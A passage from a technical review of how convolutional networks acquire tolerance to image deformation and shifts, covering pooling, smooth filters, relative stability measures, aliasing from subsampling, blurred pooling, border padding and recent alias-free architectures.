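In networks with max pooling, sensitivity to deformation increased considerably during training. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling gives a network too much stability at the start, which training then has to reduce. In *Regularized Pooling*, Otsuzuki, Hayashi and colleagues (2020) argue that max pooling is too flexible because each window takes its largest value independently of its neighbours, as if adjacent parts of an image could move in unrelated directions. Real deformations are usually smooth, so they made neighbouring windows take values from similar directions, which improved the recognition of handwritten characters and textures.

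The increase in sensitivity can be compatible with the control experiment on VGG-19, even though units in the trained network were more invariant there than units with random weights, because the two studies measured different things. Cadena and colleagues measured how much the images that excite a unit almost maximally can vary, while Ruderman and colleagues measured how much a whole layer changes when an ordinary photograph is warped. A trained unit may respond almost maximally to many versions of its preferred pattern and still react strongly when a warp takes a photograph further from that pattern or closer to it, while a random unit may have a less varied set of best images and yet hardly react to small changes in a photograph.

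### Smooth filters can replace pooling

Ruderman and colleagues proposed that convolutional filters take over the role of pooling when their weights vary smoothly from one position to the next. The three-weight filter from the first section, −1, 2, −1, stops responding when a bright pixel moves one step from the filter's centre. A smoother filter with weights 1, 2, 1 gives 2 at the centre and still gives 1 after the same move. Applying it is the same as adding neighbouring pairs of values and then adding neighbouring pairs of the results, so it contains a form of pooling.

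Normalised total variation measures a filter's smoothness by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights. A filter with weights −1, 2, −1 scores 6/4, or 1.5, and one with weights 1, 2, 1 scores 2/4, or 0.5. A uniform filter scores 0. Randomly initialised 3-by-3 filters score about 1.87.

Blurring the random filters of an untrained network made it less sensitive to deformation, and more blur reduced its sensitivity further. Smoothness alone can therefore produce tolerance. Artificial tasks, in which each class consisted of warped copies of a single handwritten digit, tested whether training produces smooth filters when a task requires tolerance. Networks trained on stronger warps learned smoother filters. Filters also became smoother during ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whichever downsampling layer the network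 had.

The deformation tolerance a network learns depends on the labels as well as the images. When Ruderman and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 picture a random but fixed label, networks with different downsampling layers no longer converged on the same pattern of sensitivity across layers. The smoothness of their filters also depended largely on the downsampling layer. Training seems to remove the initial differences in tolerance between architectures only when the task is meaningful.

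But smoothness can't be the full explanation. In networks with max pooling, the filters became smoother during training while the layers became more sensitive to deformation. Something else in the learned weights must have outweighed the smoothing, perhaps the way filters combine channels. Smoothness also depends on details of training that have little to do with the task. In *Get rich quick* (2024), small residual networks that started with smaller weights learned much smoother filters on CIFAR-10 than those that started with larger weights, at comparable accuracy. That experiment did not measure deformation tolerance.

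### Comparing a deformation with noise of the same size

A network that becomes more sensitive to deformation may simply have become more sensitive to every small change. To separate the two cases, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared smooth warps with random noise. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be undone smoothly. Let f be the output of a network or of one of its layers, τx the warped image and η noise that changes the pixels by as much as the warp does on average. Then

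$$D_f=\frac{\langle\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2\rangle},\qquad G_f=\frac{\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2\rangle},\qquad R_f=\frac{D_f}{G_f}.$$

The angle brackets stand for a typical value over test images, warps and noise, and x and z are different images. D is the sensitivity to deformation, G the sensitivity to noise, and R the relative sensitivity to deformation. An R of 0.05 means that a warp changes the squared output one twentieth as much as noise of equal size does.

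The warps are sums of sine waves with random strengths. They leave the border of the image in place and typically move pixels near the centre by about 1 pixel. Petrini and colleagues avoided much smaller movements because the result would then depend on how the computer fills in values between pixels.

Before training, R was close to 1 in every network they examined, including those with pooling layers. After training, the networks differed greatly.

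| Network | Pooling layers | R after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four hidden layers | None | Above 1 |
| LeNet | Max pooling after both convolutional layers | About 0.6 on CIFAR-10, above 1 on the other data sets |
| ResNet and EfficientNet | An average in the last layer only | Mostly 0.01 to 0.1 |

LeNet has pooling layers but gains little relative tolerance, while the two modern networks gain much more with hardly any pooling. This supports Ruderman and colleagues' claim that pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability, although the networks also differ in size, depth and training. Convolution, unlike pooling, seems important. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* reports that fully connected networks become less invariant to deformation as they learn, whereas convolutional networks learn the invariance from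 the data.

R falls partly because its denominator, G, rises. For example, if D rose from 0.02 to 0.03 during training and G rose from 0.02 to 0.6, R would fall from 1 to 0.05 even though the network had become more sensitive to deformation. Petrini and colleagues found that G always rose as they trained on more images, while D rose in some cases and fell in others. The increase in sensitivity that Ruderman and colleagues observed in networks with max pooling may therefore be part of a general increase in sensitivity, rather than a sign that training specifically removes the effect of pooling.

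For 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of R and the test error had a correlation of 0.97, and the error was roughly 0.2√R. D alone had a correlation of only 0.62 with the error. R had a smaller advantage on a reduced version of ImageNet, where the correlations were 0.74 for R and 0.69 for D, and on photographs of house numbers D did slightly better than R. Still, accurate networks tend to distinguish smooth deformations from other changes of the same size.

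Random shifts of the training images explain little of this, because leaving them out had only a small effect on R. The number of training images mattered more. On CIFAR-10, R began to fall only once the training set had about 1,000 images, and it kept falling as the set grew.

### Spatial pooling and channel pooling

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, asked how trained weights produce this tolerance. Near a point u₀, any smooth displacement field is approximately

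$$\tau(u)\approx\tau(u_0)+J\,(u-u_0),$$

where the matrix J contains the gradients of the field. The constant term shifts the neighbourhood, and the linear term stretches, rotates and shears it. For example, rotating an image by 5 degrees about a point 40 pixels away moves a small patch by 3.5 pixels and turns it by 5 degrees. Within a 3-by-3 patch, the turn moves the corner pixels by only about 0.1 pixels. In a pattern 40 pixels wide, it moves the outer parts by 1.7 pixels.

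Spatial pooling, whether by a pooling layer or by a filter with nearly equal weights, combines responses at neighbouring positions and makes a network less sensitive to the local shift. It reduces sensitivity to the linear term much less. In Mallat's bound, a larger averaging window reduces only the contribution of the displacement, and a lemma in *Random dyadic shift scattering* (2026) gives a similar result for a single one-dimensional average.

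Channel pooling combines channels whose filters are transformed versions of one another. Suppose channel A detects a vertical edge and channel B detects the same edge turned by 10 degrees. When the edge turns by 10 degrees, the response moves from A to B, and a unit that adds the two channels keeps its response. The same works for stretching and shear if the network learns suitable filters.

Channel pooling can also produce tolerance to small shifts. The complex cell built from four simple cells does this, since in a convolutional network the simple cells would be four channels at one position. The corner detector combines two complex cells at fixed places, so channel pooling can make a unit tolerant of local deformation while its response still depends on the position of the whole pattern.

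Spatial pooling can also produce shift invariance without deformation tolerance, or the reverse, depending on whether it comes before or after the network combines the parts of a pattern. The two units below detect the pair of bright dots from the first section, at pixels 10 and 20. The first unit checks for each dot separately within 2 pixels of its usual place and responds only if it finds both. The second detects two dots exactly 10 pixels apart, then takes the largest response over shifts of up to 8 pixels.

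| New positions of the dots | Pools first, then combines | Combines first, then pools |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 22 | Responds | Responds |
| 9 and 21 | Responds | No response |
| 18 and 28 | No response | Responds |

Both units use spatial pooling, but the first tolerates local deformation and the second is shift invariant. In a deep network, layers that pool and layers that combine features alternate or overlap, so many units should have some of each property, in proportions that would depend on the learned weights. This is a plausible source of the shape and texture units in VGG-19, though nobody seems to have checked by tracing those units' responses back through the weights.

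### What happens when the channels are shuffled

To separate the two kinds of pooling in trained networks, Tomasini and colleagues randomly shuffled the connections between channels in successive layers. A filter in a trained layer contains one small grid of weights, usually 3 by 3, for each channel in the layer below. Shuffling connects these grids to the wrong channels but leaves the weights within each grid unchanged. This preserves spatial pooling, because a smooth grid still averages neighbouring positions, but destroys channel pooling. In the example with the turned edge, the unit might now add channel A to a channel that detects blue spots, and it would stop responding when the edge turns.

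Tomasini and colleagues compared R in each layer before and after shuffling. If the network used only spatial pooling, shuffling would not change R in any layer. If all of the tolerance depended on how channels combine, R would stay constant with depth in the shuffled network. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, R fell with depth after shuffling, but by less than in the intact network. They conclude that the networks pool both spatially and across channels.

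They also examined the filters of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-19 with eight convolutional layers. They broke each 3-by-3 grid down into nine patterns, from a uniform one to finely alternating ones, and measured the strength of each. Training on CIFAR-10 made the filters smooth in layers 2 to 6, but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. The gaps between the intact and shuffled curves were larger at layers 1, 7 and 8, as one would expect if those layers rely more on channel combinations. After training on ImageNet, the filters were smooth in every layer except the first. The first layer probably needs sharp differences between neighbouring weights to detect edges, which later layers can then pool.

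The evidence is stronger for spatial pooling than for channel pooling. Smooth filters are visible in the weights, and blurring random filters has the expected effect. The gap after shuffling only shows that the right combination of channels matters, because shuffling destroys every feature built from several channels, including features that have nothing to do with deformation. Shuffling may also change the sensitivity to noise, which is the denominator of R. Direct evidence for channel pooling would be groups of channels with stretched, rotated or sheared copies of the same filter, together with later units that add their outputs.

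These measurements describe layers or whole networks, so, like the theoretical bounds, they cannot show whether the same units have both properties. Many units in a layer respond weakly to any given photograph, and the strongly active ones most influence the distance between two sets of activations. D and R would work equally well if f were the response of one unit, but neither Petrini and colleagues nor Tomasini and colleagues used them that way.

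### How tolerance grows with the receptive field

To study spatial pooling on its own, Tomasini and colleagues invented tasks with images that contain only two bright pixels. In one task, the network decides whether the pixels are closer together than a certain distance. In the other, the image is divided into patches, and the network decides whether both pixels lie in the same patch. The exact position of each pixel is mostly irrelevant, so averaging over neighbouring positions works well.

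The networks learned this solution without any pooling layers. In a 12-layer network trained on the distance task with one-dimensional images, the average first-layer filter had weights of 0.013, 0.002 and −0.007 before training and 0.293, 0.261 and 0.293 after training on 48 images. The trained network made no errors on new images. Shuffling the channels of larger networks trained on the two-dimensional version did almost no harm, which confirms that channel pooling played little part.

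With such uniform filters, each layer spreads the response to a bright pixel over more positions. Tomasini and colleagues call the width of this spread the effective receptive field, A. They predicted how D depends on A for networks that apply their filters at every position and for networks with strides, whose filters skip positions. They set the stride equal to the filter width, so neighbouring filters do not overlap.

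Without strides, the response to a bright pixel becomes a bell curve whose width, A, grows in proportion to the square root of the number of layers. If the pixel moves one step, so does the curve, and the squared difference between the old and new curves, relative to the curve's squared norm, is proportional to 1/A². With strides, each output counts the bright pixels in a separate patch of width A. Moving a pixel one step has no effect unless it crosses the border between two patches, which happens with probability about 1/A. The response then jumps from one output to another, which is a simple case of the aliasing that strides cause.

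| Effective width A | D without strides | D with strides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 1 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 16 pixels | 1/16 | 1/4 |

The table gives D as a multiple of its value at a width of 4 pixels. The trained networks followed these predictions through most of their layers. So for the same effective width, spatial pooling is more useful when the network keeps every position. The advantage of strides is that they increase the effective width much faster, doubling it with each layer if the filters are 2 pixels wide.

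Sensitivity to noise grew in proportion to A in both cases. Positive and negative noise would normally cancel in an average, but ReLU removes the negative part after the first layer, so the remaining noise is positive and adds up as later layers pool over more positions. This offers one reason why networks become more sensitive to noise as they become less sensitive to deformation. Together, these changes make R fall as 1/A³ without strides and 1/A² with them.

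The shift index may fall within conv3 of VGG-19 partly because the effective receptive field grows more slowly than the full one, while the shifts used in the index grow with the full one. Twelve layers of uniform three-pixel filters have a receptive field 25 pixels wide, but they spread a bright pixel into a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 2.8 pixels. For VGG-19, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 4.3 pixels in conv3_1 and 7.1 pixels in conv3_4 if every filter is uniform and max pooling spreads responses as much as averaging would. The spread would therefore grow by about two thirds while the receptive field doubles. Real filters are not uniform, so the calculation only indicates how smooth filters could widen a unit's tolerance more slowly than its receptive field.

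### Why accurate networks might learn to tolerate deformation

A correlation between low R and low test error does not show that tolerance makes a network accurate. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) proposes that tolerance and accuracy arise together because of how images are structured. A few lines are enough to draw a recognisable dog, and the drawing still shows a dog if the distances between the lines change slightly.

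They built artificial data in which each class consists of a few high-level features, each of these consists of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every feature has m interchangeable versions, which they call synonyms. Blank positions surround the informative features, so a feature can move slightly without changing the class. A network can solve the task efficiently if it learns that a feature's synonyms are equivalent and that the feature's exact position does not matter.

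In the experiments, convolutional networks became insensitive to synonym swaps and to small displacements of features at about the same number of training examples, and their test error fell at that point too. In an earlier version of the model without blanks, a network could group synonyms because they had the same statistical relation to the class. Slightly displaced copies of a feature should share that relation, so the same learning process could group them with the synonyms. If this explanation is right, deformation tolerance is partly a sign that a network has learned the right features, and increasing it by other means would not necessarily improve accuracy.

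Sharing weights across positions reduced the number of examples needed for learning. If each informative feature comes with s₀ blanks, that number grows as (s₀ + 1)² for a convolutional network and as (s₀ + 1)^L for a similar network with separate weights at every position, where L is the number of levels. With two blanks per feature and three levels, the factors are 9 and 27. Neither network has pooling layers, so weight sharing helps here without pooling. The model is far simpler than photographs, but it reproduces the correlation between deformation tolerance and accuracy.

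As of October 2026, there seem to be few newer measurements of how trained image classifiers acquire deformation tolerance. A limited amount of tolerance can instead be built into the architecture. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that take the maximum over a chosen range of transformations, such as small rotations. Pooling over all rotations would discard necessary information, because a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn. In the paper's experiments, these networks outperformed ordinary convolutional networks when training data were limited, even when the ordinary networks also trained on transformed copies of the images.

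King and colleagues also prove bounds on how much individual pooled outputs can change, which are more relevant to single units than bounds on a whole representation. However, these bounds cover only affine transformations of the whole image, such as shifts, rotations, stretches and shears, and not deformations that move different parts of a pattern in different ways.

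## Whole classifiers on shifted images: what subsampling and borders do

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that shifting photographs by one pixel could change the predicted class of up to 30% of them, even though convolution is shift equivariant and image classifiers usually train on randomly placed crops. Networks depart from pure convolution in two ways that help to explain these changes. They skip positions to save computation, and they have to fill in values beyond the edge of the image.

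Studies of whole classifiers usually report shift consistency, the share of test images whose predicted class does not change after a random shift. This score measures only the network's final answer, so neither a high nor a low score shows how sensitive the network's units are to position.

### Why only some shifts survive subsampling

A max-pooling layer that halves the resolution first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, then keeps only every second result. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates these steps separately on a signal of eight values. The table treats the signal as circular, so values shifted off one end reappear at the other.

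| Step | Original signal | Signal moved one position to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger value of each pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Every second value, after blurring | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

The two entries in the second row are the same apart from the shift, so taking the maximum preserves equivariance. Skipping positions breaks it, because no shift turns 0 1 0 1 into 1 1 1 1.

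If the input moves by two positions, the pooled signal moves by one, so equivariance still holds for even shifts. After a second pooling layer it holds only for multiples of 4, and after a fifth only for multiples of 32. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical shifts must both be multiples of 32, so only one whole-pixel shift in 1,024 qualifies. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 halve the resolution five times. For InceptionResNetV2, a deeper network, Azulay and Weiss give a total subsampling factor of 60, so only one shift in 3,600 qualifies.

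The underlying problem is aliasing, in which a rapid variation looks like a slower one because the samples are too far apart. For example, keeping only every second value of the sequence 1 0 1 0 1 0 gives all ones or all zeros, depending on where the sampling starts. According to the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if there are at least two for each cycle of its fastest variation.

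The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before skipping. In the last row of the table, each value is first replaced by a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This turns the sequence 1 0 1 0 1 0 into a constant 0.5, which stays the same whichever values are skipped. The two outputs still differ position by position, but both now average 0.75, whereas without the blur they average 0.5 and 1.

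Azulay and Weiss call a feature map "shiftable", a term from a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues, if the values at the skipped positions can be interpolated from those that remain. They prove that for any shiftable map, the sum over the remaining positions stays the same under any shift. Many modern networks average each feature map over all positions just before classifying, so their answers would be fully invariant if those maps were shiftable.

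### Consistent labels from position-sensitive units

The filter from the first section, with weights −1, 2, −1, shows that the three properties don't always occur together. Suppose a tiny classifier reports a spot whenever the sum of the filter's feature map is above 0.5. For three designs, the table compares this sum with the response of one unit.

| Bright pixel | Unit at position 3 | Sum over all positions | Sum over positions 1, 3 and 5 | Same sum, after blurring |
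|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When no positions are skipped, the classifier detects the spot wherever it lies, so its shift consistency is perfect even though each unit responds to a bright pixel at only one place. Skipping every second position makes the classifier miss half of the spots, although the remaining units are unchanged. Blurring restores the right answer everywhere.

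A final label can also change when the units barely do, because the label depends on which class has the highest score. If two classes score 5.1 and 5.0, a 3% drop in the leading score reverses their order. Shift consistency therefore depends on a classifier's confidence as well as on how much its units change.

### How often classifiers changed their answers

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a square out of each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and moved the square one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224-by-224-pixel background, and moved it one pixel. In two further tests, they filled the background with colours from the photograph or enlarged the small picture by one pixel.

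The table gives the share of photographs whose predicted class changed. Two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, supplied separately trained copies of the same networks.

| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black background, PyTorch | Black background, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | 7% | – | 19% | – |

The two copies of ResNet-50 subsample by the same amount, but one changed its answer on crops more than twice as often as the other, so architecture alone does not determine how consistent a classifier is.

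Azulay and Weiss argue that training with randomly placed crops teaches a network to ignore small shifts only in pictures like those in the training set, where photographers tend to centre their subject and show it at a certain size. To test this, they measured how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using activations near the top of ResNet-50. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the classification of the most typical photographs, but it changed that of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, even in the crop test, which matches how the networks were trained.

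Similarly, in an experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained on shrunken and displaced pictures became more consistent mainly on such pictures, and those trained on enlarged crops mainly on enlarged crops. Biscione and Bowers found that learned invariance did carry over to new objects, but these were the same size as the training objects and on the same black background.

Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers to find where in a network the sensitivity to shifts begins. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. They attribute the rise to subsampling and to the nonlinear steps between layers. The early-layer classifiers may also have changed their answers rarely because they were weak and mostly picked from a few classes, which could explain part of the rise.

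In ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2, some late feature maps responded clearly to the object at one position and not at all at another. In VGG16, the last feature map blurred and changed shape as the object moved, but its sum seemed to stay about the same in the example shown.

### Blurred pooling

Blurring had fallen out of use because max pooling gave better accuracy than the averaging layers of early networks. Zhang proposed combining max pooling with blurring by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result, and then skipping positions. The same change works for strided convolutions.

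To measure equivariance directly, Zhang trained VGG13, a smaller relative of VGG-19, on CIFAR-10. For each layer and each of the 1,024 possible shifts of a 32-by-32 image, he compared the shifted feature map with the feature map of the shifted image. Pixels shifted off one side reappeared on the other, and the convolutions wrapped around in the same way, so borders could not affect the result.

Up to the first subsampling step, the two maps were identical for every shift. After it, they matched only for even shifts, and each further pooling layer doubled the spacing between the shifts at which they matched. With blurred pooling, the mismatch was much smaller throughout the network. These measurements confirm the account of subsampling, but they were made on whole maps, not single units.

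Blurring also made the final labels more stable. When VGG13 was trained without shifted images, the widest blur raised its consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. With shifted training images, consistency was 96.6% without blur and 98.8% with the widest blur. When Zhang let training adjust a five-weight blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, so training did not produce the most stable filter available.

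On ImageNet, the gains were smaller. The table gives results for ordinary networks and for versions with a five-weight blur.

| Network | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

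AlexNet had the lowest consistency of the networks that Zhang tested, although Pospisil and colleagues found that units in its last layers keep largely the same shape preferences across positions. The two results are compatible because AlexNet is also the least accurate network in the table, so many photographs probably lie close to the border between two classes, where a small change in the units' responses can change the label.

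In the final version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on Zhang's networks. A one-pixel shift still changed the answer for about 15% of the small pictures on an unfamiliar background, and for up to 20% of atypical crops. They attribute this to nonlinear steps, which create new rapid variation after the blur. Suppose a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 spreads out a single bright pixel, and subsampling keeps every second value. The result is 4 4 for one position of the pixel and 1 6 1 after a one-pixel shift. Both add up to 8, but a threshold of 5 removes the 4s and lets the 6 through, so the next layer receives a signal only after the shift.

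*Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that Zhang's blur does not make even the pooling step exactly equivariant, and proposes a frequency-based pooling method that does. The simplest solution is to remove subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and its classifications were perfectly invariant to shifts. It was about 80% accurate, much like a similar network with subsampling, but large photographs would require too much computation.

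### How borders reveal position

A filter centred on the first pixel of an image needs a value from outside the image. Most networks supply a zero, which gives later layers information about position. For example, a filter that adds three neighbouring values turns a uniform image of seven pixels with value 1 into 2 3 3 3 3 3 2, because the sums at the two ends each include a zero. A second layer gives 5 8 9 9 9 8 5, and a third gives 13 22 26 27 26 22 13. Although the image is uniform, each value in the third layer's output corresponds to a particular distance from the nearer border.

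Each convolution carries this information further inwards. With the usual padding and a 224-pixel photograph, the borders affect about 20% of the positions in conv3_1 of VGG-19 and 38% in conv3_4. They affect every position in the last convolutional layer because its receptive field is 252 pixels wide.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks use such effects. They placed the same patch in the top left or the bottom right of an image and trained a network with a single convolutional layer to tell the two apart. The network took the maximum of its feature map over all positions, which should have erased the location, but it still learned the task.

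A filter with weights 1, 0, 0 shows how this is possible. Its output at each position is the value of the pixel to the left, so a bright pixel produces a response one position to its right. If the bright pixel is the last one, that position does not exist and the maximum is 0. Kayhan and van Gemert padded the image further so that every weight of a filter passes over every pixel. This improved classification most when there was little training data.

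In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) trained a small readout to predict a map of image coordinates, such as a smooth gradient from left to right, from the frozen features of VGG16 and a ResNet. The target map was the same for every image, so the readout could succeed only if the features contained position information. It succeeded with both networks, even on blank images, and did better with features from deeper layers. It failed when given the raw image, and did much worse with a VGG16 that had no zero padding.

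### Objects at every position

In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) studied both large and small shifts. They cut out 200 objects, such as dogs, boats and clocks, and placed each at every possible position on a white 224-by-224-pixel background. Objects 125 pixels wide gave 10,000 images each, and objects 75 pixels wide gave 22,500. For each image, they computed the cosine similarity between a layer's activations and those for the same object in the top left corner. They also trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell whether the object was in the left or the right half of the image.

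The table gives the average results for the larger objects.

| Layer | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, blurred pooling | Left or right, ordinary | Left or right, blurred pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet FC6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| AlexNet FC7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| AlexNet FC8 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50, last layer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 99.2% | 99.0% |

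Lee and colleagues mapped the similarities by position and found a regular grid in the ordinary networks, with similarity rising and falling over a few pixels. Zhang's blurred versions of the networks largely removed the grid but hardly changed the slow decline in similarity over long distances. Aliasing therefore explains the small-scale fluctuation but not most of the large-scale loss.

The similarities are hard to interpret on their own, because all the images share a white background and Lee and colleagues did not apply a correction like that of Biscione and Bowers.

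The left-right test avoids this problem. AlexNet's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so they can easily retain location. The result for ResNet-50 is surprising because that network averages each feature map over all positions before its last layer, which would erase location if the maps were equivariant.

Aliasing cannot explain the readout's 99% accuracy. The errors from subsampling repeat every 32 pixels, and a classifier given only an object's position within this cycle would be right at most 64% of the time for the 100 horizontal positions tested. Blurred pooling also barely changed the result. The zeros at the borders are the most likely source, though Lee and colleagues did not test padding. Accuracy was lower for distinguishing top from bottom, at about 90%, and they could not establish why.

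### Alias-free designs in 2025 and 2026

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) brought the shift consistency of a vision transformer close to 100%, at least for shifts that wrap around the image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them through an operation called attention. The paper started from XCiT, a vision transformer that also contains convolutions.

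Ordinary attention compares patches, and small shifts change what each patch contains. XCiT compares channels instead, using sums over all positions, like those in the Gram matrices of style transfer. These sums do not change when the image shifts. To remove aliasing elsewhere in the network, Michaeli and Soudry filtered out high frequencies before each subsampling step. They also raised the resolution before each nonlinear step and lowered it again afterwards, which addresses the problem Azulay and Weiss had found in blurred networks. They replaced the zeros at the borders with circular padding.

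They compared the result with adaptive polyphase sampling, an earlier method that keeps whichever set of positions has the most energy. In Zhang's example, it would keep 1 1 1 1 rather than 0 1 0 1 wherever the signal started. All three versions in the table are of XCiT-Small, tested on ImageNet.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Accuracy at the worst of 169 whole-pixel shifts | Training time |
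|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

Adaptive sampling handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly but is less reliable for fractional shifts, which change the pixel values. The alias-free version handles both, but takes seven times as long to train as the ordinary one. Real cameras do not wrap images around, so Michaeli and Soudry also tested shifted crops, where new content enters at one side. The alias-free network again did best, but its accuracy was no longer mathematically guaranteed.

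Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, instead use a layer that finds the strongest activation in a feature map and makes its position the origin. The layer then describes the map as a sum of smooth waves under a Gaussian envelope centred on that origin, and builds a smaller map from the description. If the image shifts, the strongest activation and the origin move with it, so the smaller map stays exactly the same.

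Four ResNets with this layer reached 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, compared with 89% to 92% for the ordinary versions. Adaptive sampling also reached 100%, with similar or slightly lower accuracy. The new layer takes about ten times as long to compute as max pooling.

Unlike ordinary pooling, the layer is invariant rather than equivariant, so every later unit is also invariant to a wrap-around shift of the whole image. This differs from the invariance of a texture unit, because if an object moves while the strongest activation stays in the background, the origin does not change and the object appears elsewhere in the smaller map.

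In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) studied how pooling in VGG16 interacts with averaging over all positions. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy rose and fell regularly as the digit moved, peaking at shifts that were multiples of the pooling window's width (2, 3 or 4 pixels), as expected from the argument about subsampling.

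They then replaced or supplemented the fully connected layers of a pretrained VGG16 and retrained only the new parts on 160 ImageNet classes. Shifts of up to 50 pixels reduced the original design's accuracy by 9 percentage points on average. Averaging the output of each pooling group over all positions reduced this drop to 5 points, with an accuracy of 63.6%. Averaging only the last group reduced it to 6 points, with an accuracy of 66.4%. A version that kept position-specific weights alongside the averages still dropped 9 points.

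Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that the fully connected layers are the main source of sensitivity to position. That is plausible for VGG16, especially with only 60,000 training images, but it cannot be the general explanation. ResNet-50 averages over all positions before its only fully connected layer, yet one-pixel shifts still changed its predictions.

### What bears on the fall in VGG-19

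Cadena and colleagues found that the shift index tends to fall from conv3_1 to conv3_4. Subsampling does not explain this, because it happens at the pooling layers and there are none between the four conv3 layers. All four are therefore exactly equivariant to shifts by multiples of 4 pixels. Subsampling could still affect comparisons between conv2 and conv3, because the spacing doubles from one to the other.

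Borders do not explain it either, because the images for each unit were exactly as large as its receptive field, so its input included no padding. In a full photograph, units of the same channel would respond differently near an edge than in the middle, but the shift index does not measure that difference.

Azulay and Weiss's finding that changed answers increase with depth comes closer, because it compares layers. But it concerns one-pixel shifts and the combined output of a whole layer, while the shift index covers one unit's response to offsets of up to 48 pixels in conv3_4. The consistency scores of Zhang, Michaeli and Soudry, and Singh and colleagues describe only final labels, so they provide no evidence for or against a fall within the network.

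The shift tolerance of individual units may also affect the stability of the whole classifier. Azulay and Weiss point out that subsampling preserves the smooth feature map of a unit with broad tolerance, but not the sharp peaks produced by a unit that responds only when a feature is exactly centred. If units in conv3_4 are more sensitive to small shifts than those in conv3_1, the pooling layer after conv3_4 will cause more aliasing, and the final label may become less stable. A tolerance of a few pixels would prevent this, so a shape unit can reject large shifts without making the label less stable.

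Blurred pooling might also change the units themselves. In Zhang's VGG13, the learned filters were smoother with wider blurs, by the same measure Ruderman and colleagues used. Smoother filters should make individual units more tolerant of small shifts, but nobody seems to have measured the shift index in a network with blurred pooling.
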